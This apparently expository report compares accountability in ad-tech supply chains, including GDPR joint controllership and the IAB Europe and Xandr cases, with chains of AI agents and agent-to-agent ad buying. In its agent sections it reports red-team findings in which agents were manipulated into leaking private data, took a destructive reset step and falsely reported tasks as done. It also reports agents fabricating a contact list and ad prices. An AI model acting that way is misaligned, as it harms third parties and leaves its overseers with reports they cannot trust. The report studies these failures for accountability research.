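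Suppose an app and an SSP are joint controllers, both are at fault, and their misuse of a woman's data costs her €100. Under Article 82 she can claim the whole €100 from either of them. If she chooses the SSP, it must pay her and can then try to recover the app's share. If the app has gone bankrupt, the SSP bears the loss, whereas under sequential liability the app's failure to pay would have excused the SSP. A company can escape liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the harm.

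This is one legal answer to the problem of many hands, but it depends on who counts as a controller. The hardest case so far involved an organisation that neither bought nor sold ads.

### The body that wrote the consent standard

IAB Europe is a trade association for digital advertising. In 2017 it introduced the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), a standard for asking people's permission to use their data. Suppose a visitor to a website agrees to let companies measure ads but refuses personalised ads. Software on the site turns her choices into a code called a TC String, which travels with the bid request. Each company that receives the request is supposed to read the code and do only what she has allowed.

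In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority decided that IAB Europe was a joint controller for both the TC Strings and companies' later use of people's data in ad auctions. It fined the association €250,000. IAB Europe replied that it only managed the framework. It appealed to the Market Court in Brussels, which referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

The CJEU's *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (March 2024) holds that a TC String is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as the address of the reader's device. It also holds that an organisation that sets rules for consent is a joint controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes and so helps to determine why and how the processing happens, even if it never has access to the data. But its responsibility does not automatically extend to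 what others do with the data afterwards.

The Market Court applied this test in May 2025, and Freshfields' *Brussels Market Court clarifies GDPR roles in AdTech* (2025) explains the court's reasoning. IAB Europe influenced the "why" because it shared its members' aim of recording and passing on people's choices, and promoted the framework in the industry's interest. It influenced the "how" because it decided what a TC String contained and how companies had to collect and send it, and could suspend companies that broke the rules. The court therefore held IAB Europe jointly responsible for the strings. It annulled the authority's decision on procedural grounds, but issued its own decision imposing the same fine.

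Although it was a controller, IAB Europe had no legal basis for processing the strings, had not told the public about its role, and had left the framework out of its record of processing. It also had no agreement with the other joint controllers. It tested consent software before companies began using it, but did not check the strings they then sent and had no effective way to detect altered ones. If a website recorded a reader's refusal as consent, every company further along the chain could follow the standard correctly and still use her data against her wishes.

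IAB Europe's responsibility ended once the string had been created and shared. The court required evidence of influence at each stage, and the authority had not shown that IAB Europe influenced why or how companies used data in the auctions. If a DSP ignores a valid refusal and builds a profile of the reader, the DSP is responsible. This limit applies to controllers under the GDPR, and SCL's *CJEU issues ruling in IAB Europe referral about auctioning of personal data* notes that the CJEU left open any civil liability under national law.

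#### Does this punish good standards?

IAB Europe's *CJEU Judgement of 7 March 2024 in TCF Case* (2024) warns that such a broad idea of control will discourage organisations from writing standards, since every organisation that writes standards has an interest in making them useful. The worry has some basis, because the Market Court treated the power to suspend companies as evidence of control, and a cautious association might therefore publish rules and leave enforcement to someone else. But IAB Europe did much more than publish a format, and it was the only organisation that could change the framework for everyone. The consequences for it have also been modest so far. Its chief executive, Townsend Feehan, called the narrower responsibility "manageable from a liability perspective" in AdExchanger's *The Legality Of RTB In Europe Has Been Settled*.

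The case led to better records and checks. In 2023, during the appeal, IAB Europe released a new version of the framework. It required companies to state what data they collected and how long they kept it, and barred them from personalising ads without consent, according to Alliance Digitale's *FAQ* (2025). IAB Europe also introduced new audits, and companies must now hand over consent logs for auditing without undue delay. The Market Court ruled only on the older version, so it did not decide whether these changes were enough.

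### Rulings since 2025

In January 2026 the Market Court annulled the Belgian authority's approval of IAB Europe's plan for fixing the framework. According to IAB Europe (2026), several measures in the plan assumed that the association was also responsible for the later processing, and the authority had not given it a chance to comment. The authority now has to make a new, narrower decision.

Other rulings have been stricter with companies that handle the data themselves. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) requires an online marketplace to identify ads containing sensitive personal data before it publishes them, then verify that the advertiser is the person the data describes or has that person's explicit consent. The case concerned ads that users place on a marketplace, and its consequences for automated auctions are less clear.

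Norway's data protection authority addressed auctions directly on 2 October 2026, when it fined Xandr, an ad technology company that Microsoft now owns, 92 million kroner (about €8.5 million). Xandr had received data from Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. The data included advertising IDs and showed that people used the app, which the authority treated as information about their sexual orientation. Xandr argued that it was following Grindr's instructions and that Grindr was responsible for getting consent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*.

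The authority rejected this defence. It held that Xandr was a joint controller both as an SSP and as a DSP, and that Grindr's users had not given valid consent. The European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) summarises the principle as "accountability cannot be outsourced", meaning that each joint controller must verify for itself that the consent is valid and covers its own processing. Xandr could still appeal when the decision came out.

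### What each rule gives companies a reason to do

Under sequential liability, an SSP has less reason to assess whether a DSP will pay, though it still needs to know whether the DSP has paid. The clause does give the SSP a reason to record which publishers' space each DSP bought, because it needs that information to reclaim money after a DSP fails. The publisher may have to rely on the SSP's records, since the publisher's own records show the ads but not necessarily who paid for them.

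Joint controllership gives a company a reason to check how data was handled before it arrived. An SSP cannot rely on an app's claim alone that its users consented, and must be able to show that its own processing was lawful. But a company can still ignore stages over which it has no influence, and may try to limit its influence for that reason. The rule also covers only personal data, so it would not have helped the publishers that MediaMath left unpaid.

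Enforcement has been slow. The Norwegian Consumer Council complained about Xandr in January 2020, nearly seven years before the decision. The fine goes to the state, so Grindr users who want compensation would have to claim it separately.

The effectiveness of a duty to keep records also depends on the penalty for destroying them. The authority found that Xandr had deleted documentation about its use of Grindr data while knowing it was under investigation. The authority could still prove its case because the Consumer Council had hired a security firm, mnemonic, to test the data flows in 2019, and Xandr did not control the results.

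## How far chains of AI agents resemble the ad supply chain

Several features made ad supply chains hard to trace. Each company kept its own records, buyers relied on what sellers declared about themselves, intermediaries earned fees on bad impressions as well as good ones, and auctions ran too fast for anyone to watch. Chains of AI agents share some of these features much more than others. Unlike bidding software, agents also exchange open-ended instructions, which changes what can go wrong and what an investigator can find out afterwards.

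### Several companies with separate records

The resemblance depends first on how many organisations run the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments into three tiers on this basis. Australia's industry department funded the report, which is analysis, not government policy. Under "singular governance", one organisation runs every agent. Under "federated governance", several organisations bring agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, as sellers in an online marketplace do. In "open environments", agents deal with unknown counterparties without shared rules. The report puts ad auctions in the federated tier.

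Most agents today seem to belong in the singular tier. Reid and colleagues consulted people from marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that in mid-2026 companies had plenty of agents but rarely connected them deliberately. Coding tools were the main exception, since one agent often starts several others to work on parts of a task. In customer service, one agent may route a query to a specialist, but it passes on the whole request, so little can get lost. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for these consultations, which is a small sample of a fast-changing market.

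When a company's agents deal with other businesses, they often deal with a person. Pactum's agents negotiate with human suppliers for Walmart, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates with freight carriers, most of whom are human. Agent payments are more developed. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets an agent complete a purchase with the cardholder's authority, and the shop, its bank and the card issuer can each see that an agent made it. A hotel booking that passes through three companies' agents, like the one in Lisbon, is still less common than these negotiations or payments.

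Reid and colleagues warn that a chain of agents that crosses company boundaries can become a "broken attribution chain", in which each company has logged its own agents but nobody can join the logs. PwC had much the same problem with 88% of the ad impressions it tried to match in 2020. Reid and colleagues base their warning on how companies build their systems, with logs and identity checks that normally stop at the company's own boundary. They give no match rate for agents and no count of investigations that failed for this reason.

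### Identities that nobody has checked

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides more direct evidence that agents rely on unverified identities. According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could link its 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents per person. One person can have good reasons to run several agents, so the ratio doesn't prove fraud, but anyone who treated each account as an independent opinion would be badly misled. One person could hide behind many accounts on Moltbook, whereas in a dark pool many websites hide behind one account.

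Agents can also have the same problem as a dark pool. If several of a company's agents share one login, the log may show what was done through it but not for which person or department. Reid and colleagues say that mature technology can prevent this within a company by giving each agent its own identity and a named owner. In open environments, no widely trusted body issues such identities, and nobody can force the operator of a privately run agent to obtain one.

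An agent may also accept a person's false claim about who he is. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, file storage and access to a chat server, then had 20 AI researchers spend two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, which has public weights, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who was supposed to be in charge of it.

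One researcher wrote to an agent called Jarvis, mentioned its fictional owner by name, and invented an urgent project. Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number that appeared in one of the owner's emails. But when the researcher asked for the emails themselves, Jarvis sent them, including the Social Security number and a bank account number. Another agent, Ash, gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine of them.

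Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist, so their study doesn't measure how common they are. The agents ran on an early version of their software that often broke down, and agents built on newer models may do better. Still, a DSP that receives a suspicious bid request can at least look up the seller in a public file, whereas Jarvis relied on what the stranger had written.

### Who gains when agents do more work

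An SSP can earn its fee on an ad that nobody should have bought. Some companies in an agent chain could have a similar incentive, but there is little evidence for this.

A failure in AI Village, a project in which several AI agents share a workspace, shows how needless work can build up. In mid-2025 four of its agents were organising an event, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, which the other agents then treated as proof that the list existed. Reid and colleagues report that the agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for it, even though people kept telling them there was no list.

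A company that charges for computing by the hour or by the word would have earned money from that search, though nobody appears to have encouraged it. If the traveller pays a flat monthly subscription for her assistant, however, its operator loses money on every wasted step. The booking company earns a commission and may prefer a quick, expensive booking to a careful one. Incentives in an agent chain therefore depend on each company's contract. The customer is also more likely to complain, because a bad €480 hotel room is much easier to notice than a bad half-cent ad impression.

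### Speed and volume

Forecasters often assume that agent markets will run at machine speed. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an economy in which agents trade at "speeds beyond direct human oversight", and compares it to high-frequency trading, where software buys and sells shares in fractions of a second. Automated trading probably helped set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices.

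The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested worked very differently from the ad supply chain. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to work independently. By default, they checked for new work every 30 minutes, whereas a bidder in an ad auction may have 120 milliseconds to respond.

Even slow agents can take more actions than their supervisors can review. Reid and colleagues note that people who face constant approval requests get tired and start approving them by reflex. Adding agents makes this worse. The ad trade had the same problem, since nobody could have inspected 267 million impressions at any speed.

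When a task takes days, the agent's spending limit can also change before the task is finished, which can hardly happen in an ad auction. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. The agent negotiates with a supplier's agent for several days. During this time, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its own system. But the agent checked the limit only at the start, and it agrees to a price above $10,000. Even if both companies' logs were complete and consistent, the companies would still have to argue about whether the sale was binding.

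### Instructions have no sum to reconcile

A bid is a fixed-format message that includes a price, so when the DSP's and SSP's figures differ, an auditor can tell how much money is missing. Instructions passed between AI agents have no equivalent figure to compare. If the Lisbon traveller's requirement that she be able to cancel is lost before it reaches the hotel, she pays €480 for the room and every invoice in the chain can be correct, so an auditor comparing the payments would find no discrepancy.

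To find the error, someone would have to compare what each company's agent received with what it passed on, and decide whether the meaning had changed. A fixed format would help, but less than it did in advertising. Reid and colleagues point out that two companies can use the same field, such as "deadline" or "authorised", to mean different things. PwC had the same problem with "gross" and "net" revenue.

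Agents also have far more discretion than bidding software, which mostly decides whether to bid and how much. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher called Natalie gave Ash a made-up password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually suggested resetting its whole email account. Natalie agreed, and confirmed when Ash checked with her. The reset wiped the email setup on Ash's machine, and Ash's owner, Chris, had to reinstall it. Ash reported that the password was gone, but it was still in the mailbox on the email company's server.

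One agent's actions can set off another's. The following day, Chris asked Ash to post a summary of the previous day, and Ash published a long account on Moltbook. A day later, acquaintances outside the laboratory told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. In the entry, the agent accused Ash of deleting Natalie's password without authorisation, though she had asked for the deletion.

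Natalie asked for the reset and Chris asked for the post, but neither asked for an accusation. Chris had also given Ash control of an email account but no way to delete messages. The model's developer had influenced how Ash would respond to such requests, and someone else was running the agent that made the accusation. Shapira and colleagues ask who is responsible when an agent faces conflicting demands like these, and say they don't have an answer.

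This is the problem of many hands on a small scale. Missing records are not the main reason for it, because the researchers have published their full chat logs. As with the image-hosting site, that doesn't mean nobody is responsible. Whoever ran the accusing agent was in the best position to check and correct what it published. But the entry has since disappeared, and the researchers learned of it only because someone happened to tell them.

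### People who never joined the chain

Ad chains harm outsiders too, such as the children in the pictures on the image-hosting site and the Grindr users whose data reached Xandr. Agents may reach many more outsiders, because an agent with a browser and an email account can contact almost anyone. The people who wrote the nine emails that Ash handed over had not agreed to deal with an agent.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) looked at whether public documents about agents explain what such people can do. They collected 46 research papers and 17 other documents, mostly technical guides, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded whether each document clearly described certain functions, such as a way to stop the agent before it does something important.

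| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| A check before an important action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to undo or repair the action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
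| A way for people to challenge the action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(Three rows add up to 62 because the study marked one document "not applicable".)

Shi and DiFranzo found that nearly half of the documents they examined clearly recognised that agents affect third parties, but that the documents rarely provided for notifying those people or letting them object. The only document with a clear way to challenge an action was about contestable AI in general, not a particular agent.

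These figures describe only what the documents disclose, and many of the systems may have safeguards that the documents leave out. A research paper about programming has little reason to explain a company's complaints procedure. The researchers also chose documents with a lot of technical detail, and one person classified them all without a second person checking. The large "partly" column matters too, because 28 documents said something about challenging an action. Still, the contrast between records and remedies is wide, and it appeared in both the research papers and the other documents.

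Suppose an agent changes a flight for two people at the request of one of them. The second traveller may have no access to the conversation, no reference number for the agent's action and no idea which company to contact. An unpaid publisher at least has a contract with its SSP. Shi and DiFranzo argue that even a complete technical log may not help someone in the second traveller's position. In their view, companies gain from agents that need less supervision, while users and outsiders have to prove that something went wrong.

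### Better records, if someone reads them

Agents can leave much richer records than bids do. An operator can keep the original instruction, every message between agents, and every tool call and its result. When one organisation runs the whole chain, Reid and colleagues consider it practical to log everything and to give each running agent its own ID, so that investigators can tell identical copies apart. A company can log its own agents without anyone else's agreement. This is a large advantage over advertising, where PwC spent nine months getting records from technology companies.

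An agent's own account is not enough, though. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported finishing a task that it had not finished. Chris discovered that Ash's report was wrong by looking in the mailbox on the email company's server. He compared two independent records of the same event, as PwC did with the DSP's log and the SSP's. The reasoning a model writes out before it acts can also help investigators, but Reid and colleagues caution that it doesn't always match what the model then does.

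Even with perfect logs, there may be no single mistake to find. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that comes from many individually reasonable actions. They say an investigator can then attribute the outcome only to the whole group of agents that took part.

More detailed records are also harder to share. A log of the Lisbon booking might contain the traveller's calendar, her card details and anything else she told her assistant. Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can turn into surveillance, and suggest giving each person only the part of the record they need. Companies that took months to agree to release records of half-cent ad impressions may be even more reluctant to release these logs, and would have better reasons.

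Someone also has to look at the records and act on them. Reid and colleagues suggest that monitoring changes to the shared files in AI Village would have flagged the empty contact list as odd. A tag showing who created the file, and on what evidence, would have distinguished it from a real list. The project banned o3 only after the model had spread false information for months.

One organisation, Sage, runs AI Village, so this example shows slow correction, not a broken chain. If three companies ran the agents, one would have to notice the problem, work out whose agent had caused it and persuade the others to look, which would probably take longer. Stopping the behaviour would also be harder, because an operator can ban an agent only from its own platform. No company in the Lisbon chain could shut down the other two companies' agents.

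### An ad exchange for agents

Some researchers think the ad auction is a good model for a market in agents. In *Agent Exchange* (2025), Yang, Wen and colleagues propose a system based on real-time bidding, which they admire for letting many self-interested companies trade through standard messages in under 100 milliseconds. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, cites *Agent Exchange* as an early example of the infrastructure agent markets would need.

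In the proposed system, a user-side platform turns a person's request into a structured task with a budget, a deadline and a required quality. The exchange sends the task to "agent hubs", which each manage a team of agents. The hubs bid, and the exchange picks a winner based on price, quality, time and risk. The winning hub then divides the work among its agents, sometimes through a second auction. In one example, three hubs compete to arrange a business trip to Beijing for someone with a budget of $3,000. One offers a $5,500 trip for a fee of $200 plus 3% of the cost, so its fee would rise with the price of the trip.

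Yang and colleagues recognise that a single-round auction is not enough for tasks that need a team. But they simulate only a single round of matching agents to tasks, and they assume that every agent has full information and reports its abilities honestly. Ad buyers could not safely assume honest reporting.

The simulation scores the ability of ten real software tools from a public registry by the share of a set of keywords that each tool's description contains. For handling files, the keywords are "file", "read", "write", "directory", "path", "move" and "copy". A tool whose description has three of these seven words scores about 0.43, and one with all seven scores 1. The developer of the first tool could therefore more than double its score by adding the four missing words to the description, without improving the tool. For a real market, Yang and colleagues propose standard tests, reviews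 by other agents and comparisons with past performance, but they did not simulate any of these.

Even with honest agents, the auction scored slightly lower than three simpler methods. Over 1,350 trials, its average quality was 0.934 out of 1, compared with 0.938 or 0.939 for the simpler methods and 0.929 for choosing agents at random. Two of the simpler methods also varied less in the paper's own table, although the paper describes the auction's results as the most consistent. The results do not show that agents need an auction, but the simulation may have been too easy to reveal differences between the methods, since random choice worked almost as well.

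A central exchange would make tracing easier because it would have access to every task, bid and payment that passed through it. But a hub bids as a single participant. Unless the hub discloses which agents did the work, the user is in the same position as an advertiser buying from a reseller that sells space on 500 websites through one account. The proposal does include a platform that keeps detailed audit trails, mainly so that the hub can pay each agent according to its contribution. The proposal doesn't explain who would compensate the user if the task went wrong.

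In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues call for tamper-proof records of what agents do and standard audit trails that investigators can interpret. They say these would make questions of liability "tractable" without settling them. They also want markets to trace credit for a good result back through every agent that contributed to it. This could give companies a financial reason to keep good records, since an agent with no evidence of its contribution might not get paid. The incentive would be much weaker after a failure, because a company whose agent contributed could be better off if nobody could prove it.

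## AI agents that buy and sell advertising

The two kinds of chain have begun to meet in advertising, where some agencies now let AI agents book ad space from other AI agents that represent publishers. These agents mostly do the work of an agency's buyer and a publisher's salesperson, agreeing on a package of ads and a price. Older software then delivers the ads. Scope3, Yahoo, PubMatic and three other companies launched a set of rules for the messages between agents, the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), in October 2025, and IAB Tech Lab has a rival programme. Jochen Schlosser, technology chief at the ad platform Adform, says very little money passes through either (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*).

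### Booking a campaign under AdCP

Suppose the car manufacturer wants to spend $20,000 on video ads at news.example, and its agency's agent deals with the publisher's agent. AdCP's task guide lists the main steps, and the *Release notes* for AdCP 3.1 explain the negotiation.

1. The seller's agent lists the websites whose space it may sell. The buyer's agent can compare this list with adagents.json, a file in which each publisher names its authorised agents.
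2. The buyer's agent sends a brief in ordinary language, such as "video for parents who may buy a car this year", with limits on budget and type of ad. The seller's agent replies in about a minute with suitable packages and prices.
3. The agents can revise a draft proposal. When the buyer's agent asks to finalise it, the seller commits to a price and terms until a stated expiry time.
4. The buyer's agent accepts by placing an order that cites the proposal, and the seller's agent returns a campaign ID. This can take minutes or days, because a person may have to approve the order.
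5. The buyer's agent uploads the ads, which may also need approval.
6. While the campaign runs, the buyer's agent can request a delivery report with totals for impressions, spending and clicks.

If the buyer later asks for a change that goes beyond the quote, the seller's agent must ask for a new quote. The gap between the third and fourth steps would also give an agent an obvious moment to recheck its spending limit before accepting, since the limit may have changed during a long negotiation.

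The amount of human involvement varies. When AdCP launched, Anne Coghlan of Scope3 said that "there is always a human in the loop" and that large campaigns needed a person's approval, according to AdExchanger's *The Ad Context Protocol Aims To Make Sense Of Agentic Ad Demand*. But Fluency, an advertising software vendor, describes a purchase made from LG Ads with real money and no human intervention the day after the launch. Prebid's open-source software for sellers' agents lets each seller choose whether to require manual approval, according to its guide *Create Media Buy*.

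Orders like this are easier to supervise than auctions, because a $20,000 order is worth some staff time. The delivery report is less helpful, because it comes from the seller's side and contains only totals.

### Building on the older standards

IAB Tech Lab calls its programme the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP). PPC Land (2026) describes three parts: a framework for running agents inside auction systems, toolkits for building buyers' and sellers' agents, and a registry of agents. The toolkits extend standards that the industry already has. Agents use OpenRTB for auctions, OpenDirect for direct orders and the Deals API for negotiated deals. IAB Tech Lab's chief executive, Anthony Katsur, argues that adding new standards would create fragmentation, according to The Current's *IAB Tech Lab announces an agentic roadmap* (2026). (The Trade Desk owns The Current.)

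Schlosser thinks AAMP and AdCP do largely the same job on different foundations. A developer who uses AAMP has to know how OpenRTB handles deals and identifiers, while AdCP describes what the seller's system must do but not how. The difference affects tracing because an AAMP campaign that runs through OpenRTB can carry a SupplyChain object, with its known gaps. Under AdCP, what can be traced after the booking depends on the system the seller uses to deliver the ads.

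Shailley Singh, IAB Tech Lab's chief operating officer, lists 13 functions that both AdCP and AAMP cover (Rijo, 2026, *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says*). Singh rejects some commentators' suggestion of using AdCP to plan campaigns and AAMP to run the auctions. Because of this overlap, a company that supports both would do much of the work twice.

When price data was missing, earlier versions of AAMP's agents could invent a price per thousand impressions that looked just like a real one, a problem ordinary bidding software doesn't have. PPC Land's *AAMP 2.3 blocks AI agents from inventing ad prices* explains that, to fix this, the July 2026 version records where each price in a negotiation came from. That version also lets buyers exclude vendors they have not approved, although this check is off by default. In September, IAB Tech Lab (2026) announced AAMP 3.0, which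 includes a standard format for requests and proposals.

### What the Agent Registry checks

The registry opened in March 2026. IAB Tech Lab's *Framing the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP) Initiative* presents it as a way for companies to know "who (or what) they are transacting with". According to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab's Agent Registry hits 10 with Amazon* (2026), an entry must include the agent's name and internet address and the company's domain. It can also include the company's legal name, the agent's category (such as SSP or data provider) and up to ten endorsements or certifications.

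IAB Tech Lab's registration system has three checks. The company proves that it controls its domain by adding a code to the domain's public settings. The system tests whether the agent's address responds. It also checks the company's ID in the industry's privacy frameworks, such as the consent standard that IAB Europe runs. PPC Land reports that the domain, legal entity and privacy ID must all agree before an entry is approved. But the privacy ID is optional, and on 11 March only one of the ten entries, PubMatic's, had one.

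The registry partly shares the weakness of self-declared seller lists. It improves on them because an outside body checks that a company controls its domain and runs a working server, but a company can pass both checks while lying about its business. The low-quality site fakesportsnews.example could pass both. The checks also don't show whose ad space an agent may sell. All ten entries in March were servers that offer tools to AI models, and none used the separate standard for communication between agents.

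AdCP's adagents.json file lets publishers specify which agents may sell their ad space. Scope3's chief executive, Brian O'Kelley, argues that ads.txt lets a publisher name a seller but not specify which part of a site, which country or which dates the permission covers. With adagents.json, a publisher could authorise one agent to sell homepage video in the United States and Canada until the end of June. PPC Land's *ads.txt is ten years old. adagents.json wants to replace it* (2026) adds that the publisher can label the relationship as direct, delegated or an ad network, and can list keys for checking an agent's signed replies.

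This would expose an agent that claimed to represent a newspaper without the newspaper's permission, but not a false claim that the publisher and the agent both made. For example, the owner of sportsnews.example could also let its agent sell space on fakesportsnews.example, and describe the relationship as direct on both sites. More detailed files also take more work to maintain, and many publishers' ads.txt files are already very long.

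### Removing intermediaries or replacing them

Omnicom, one of the largest advertising groups, hopes that agents will let it buy advertising more directly from publishers. Its chief executive, John Wren, told analysts in April 2026 that intermediaries between the company and publishers "take a toll", according to MediaCat's *AI will bring Omnicom closer to publishers*. On the same call, its technology chief, Paolo Yuvienco, said Omnicom had begun making real agent-to-agent purchases for several clients. Wren said the process was producing better prices, according to MediaPost's *Omnicom Routinizes Agentic Buys, Compresses Media Supply Chain*.

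Some people who work for publishers agree. Justin Wohl, a consultant for Salon, says in Digiday's *The case for and against agentic media buying* that agents put the buyer in direct contact with the publisher's ad server. A direct deal would save only part of the current fees, though, because someone still has to deliver the ads, check them and collect the money.

An agency is also an intermediary. AdExchanger's *Omnicom has an AI-powered plan to cut out ad tech middlemen* points out that Omnicom would keep its own margin, and mentions principal-based buying, in which an agency buys ad space itself and resells it to clients. If the agency doesn't disclose its markup, a client could replace a 15% platform fee with a 15% markup and know less about where the money went.

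The Trade Desk's chief executive, Jeff Green, has a different objection. He told analysts that connecting one advertiser to one publisher in effect creates another ad network, and that doing this across the market would create "hundreds of thousands of ad networks". That number is plausible, since 1,000 advertisers and 500 publishers could form 500,000 pairs. Green has an interest in the outcome because direct deals would bypass intermediaries such as The Trade Desk's DSP.

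A common protocol would reduce the fragmentation, because every pair could exchange the same kinds of messages. Schlosser estimates that custom connections for SSP deals take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 on a shared standard. But each pair would still have its own prices and reports. An advertiser that wanted to compare 500 publishers, or avoid showing one person the same ad on ten sites, would need a way to combine them, which another company could easily sell as a service.

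Ryan Maynard manages programmatic sales operations at Raptive, a company that sells ads for publishers. In *Agentic Advertising Isn't Reducing Intermediaries. It's Just Rebuilding Them*, he writes that the average publisher works with more than 25 supply-side platforms (SSPs). Each promised extra revenue, but most brought the same buyers along with more cost and complexity. Maynard thinks publishers could now add agents in the same way, with one of their own, others from SSPs and still more from data companies.

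Maynard also expects companies that run both buyers' and sellers' agents to favour their own sellers. He thinks control of payments and reporting may matter more than who builds the agents. He expects Scope3, PubMatic and Magnite, among others, to want to act as clearing houses, which would collect money from buyers and pay it to publishers, much as SSPs did before MediaMath's bankruptcy. He advises publishers to choose one main sales agent and, where they can, collect payment directly from their largest buyers.

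The early purchases give Maynard's warning some support. The agency Butler/Till used Anthropic's Claude to negotiate with PubMatic's agent. Butler/Till's strategy chief, Scott Ensign, told Digiday (2026) that prices were lower than expected, partly because the route to the publisher was shorter. But PubMatic is an SSP, so an intermediary was still involved. A second purchase, directly from Yahoo, came closer to what Omnicom describes. Neither position has strong evidence yet, and both could turn out to be right if agents remove some companies from the route while a few clearing houses gain more control over what remains.

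#### Who pays for the computing

Agents also add a cost, because someone has to pay for computing each time an agent reads a brief or writes a counter-offer. Digiday's editors called this "a new ad tech tax" at an industry summit in May 2026, but gave no figures. The cost may be small. If the car manufacturer's agent contacted 40 sellers and each exchange cost 50 cents, the total would be $20, or 0.1% of the $20,000 budget.

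A small charge can be hard to find on an invoice because an agency could include it in its fee, a seller could add it to the price of the ads, or a platform could spread it across all its clients. Version 3.1 of AdCP introduced price receipts for individual ads that agents generate, which would help a buyer itemise that part of the charge. It is harder to assign a share of a negotiating agent's running costs to one client, especially if the agent works for many. Rijo notes that platforms will also decide how much of the engineering cost of supporting the two protocols to include in their fees.

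### Tests so far

The largest reported number of deals comes from VIOOH, a marketplace for digital billboards. Its seller's agent automated more than 100 deals in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo. Omnicom mentioned several clients but didn't say how much they spent. Paul Bannister, Raptive's strategy chief, told Digiday that Raptive's tests involved budgets "in the dollars". These figures don't cover the whole market, and some of the deals may not have used AdCP or AAMP, but they suggest that most buyers are still experimenting.

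Buyers have reason to be careful. Agency staff at Digiday's summit complained about agents that gave incorrect prices. The drug company Bayer requires spending caps and human approval of any change an agent recommends.

A game at the summit also showed how an instruction can change on its way to the seller. Each team had $6,000 to spend through an AI buyer on Netflix ads with a minimum price of $30 per thousand impressions. The winning team asked for 300,000 impressions at under $30 per thousand, but its agent's written offer included neither number. The seller's agent still replied that the requested price was too low, so the price may have reached it some other way. The team then offered $35 and got 171,428 impressions. Someone with only the written offer could not have worked out what the team had asked for.

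### What an audit would have to match

Nobody appears to have published an end-to-end audit of a campaign that agents bought. For the car manufacturer's campaign, an auditor would need to make at least these comparisons:

| Records to compare | Who holds them | What a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The client's instructions and the agent's brief | Advertiser and agency | A lost or altered requirement |
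| The seller's final quote and the buyer's order | Operators of both agents | An invented or altered price |
| The order and the publisher's authorisation on that date | Seller's agent and publisher | A sale without permission |
| The delivery report and logs of individual ads | Seller's agent, publisher's ad server and verification company | Ads that did not run as promised |
| The client's payment and the publisher's receipt | Advertiser, agency, any clearing house and publisher | An undisclosed fee or markup |
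| Computing charges and usage records | Agency or platform, and AI provider | Charges for another client's work |

AdCP should make some of this easier. It has a task for retrieving audit logs, according to Fluency, and its software documentation includes an identifier for tracing a request across agents. To connect the booking to the ads people saw, the publisher's ad server would also have to record the campaign ID with each impression.

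Tracing the money could be simpler than it was for PwC. At a fixed price of $25 per thousand, the manufacturer's $20,000 buys 800,000 impressions. If the publisher received only $16,000 for the order, the auditor could find the $4,000 difference without matching individual impressions, then ask the agency and any clearing house to explain it. The auditor would still need log-level data to check whether all 800,000 ads ran where the seller promised. If the seller's agent passed the order to an SSP for delivery, the auditor would need the SSP's logs too.

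## Records that would make a chain of agents traceable

An auditor of the car manufacturer's campaign would have to work with records that each company designed for its own use. Tracing would be easier if every company in a chain of agents recorded the same few facts each time one party handed a task to another: who delegated the task, who received it, what it was, what limits applied, what the recipient did, and an identifier that stays the same along the whole chain.

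### One booking, three hand-overs

Take the Lisbon booking again, and suppose the third company's hotel tool is also an agent. The traveller asks her assistant for a refundable room. The assistant hires the booking agent, which asks the reservation agent for a "flexible" rate. The reservation agent books a room whose dates she can change but whose price she can't get back, and charges her card €480. Complete records would look like this:

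| | Traveller to assistant | Assistant to booking agent | Booking agent to reservation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-over | 1 | 2, following 1 | 3, following 2 |
| Shared task identifier | LX-7 | LX-7 | LX-7 |
| Time | 10:00 | 10:01 | 10:03 |
| Task | Three nights in Lisbon, refundable | Three nights in Lisbon, refundable | Three nights in Lisbon, flexible rate |
| Limits | €600, until midnight | €600, until midnight | €500, until 11:00 |
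| What the recipient did | Hired the booking agent | Asked the reservation agent for a room | Booked a room and charged €480 |

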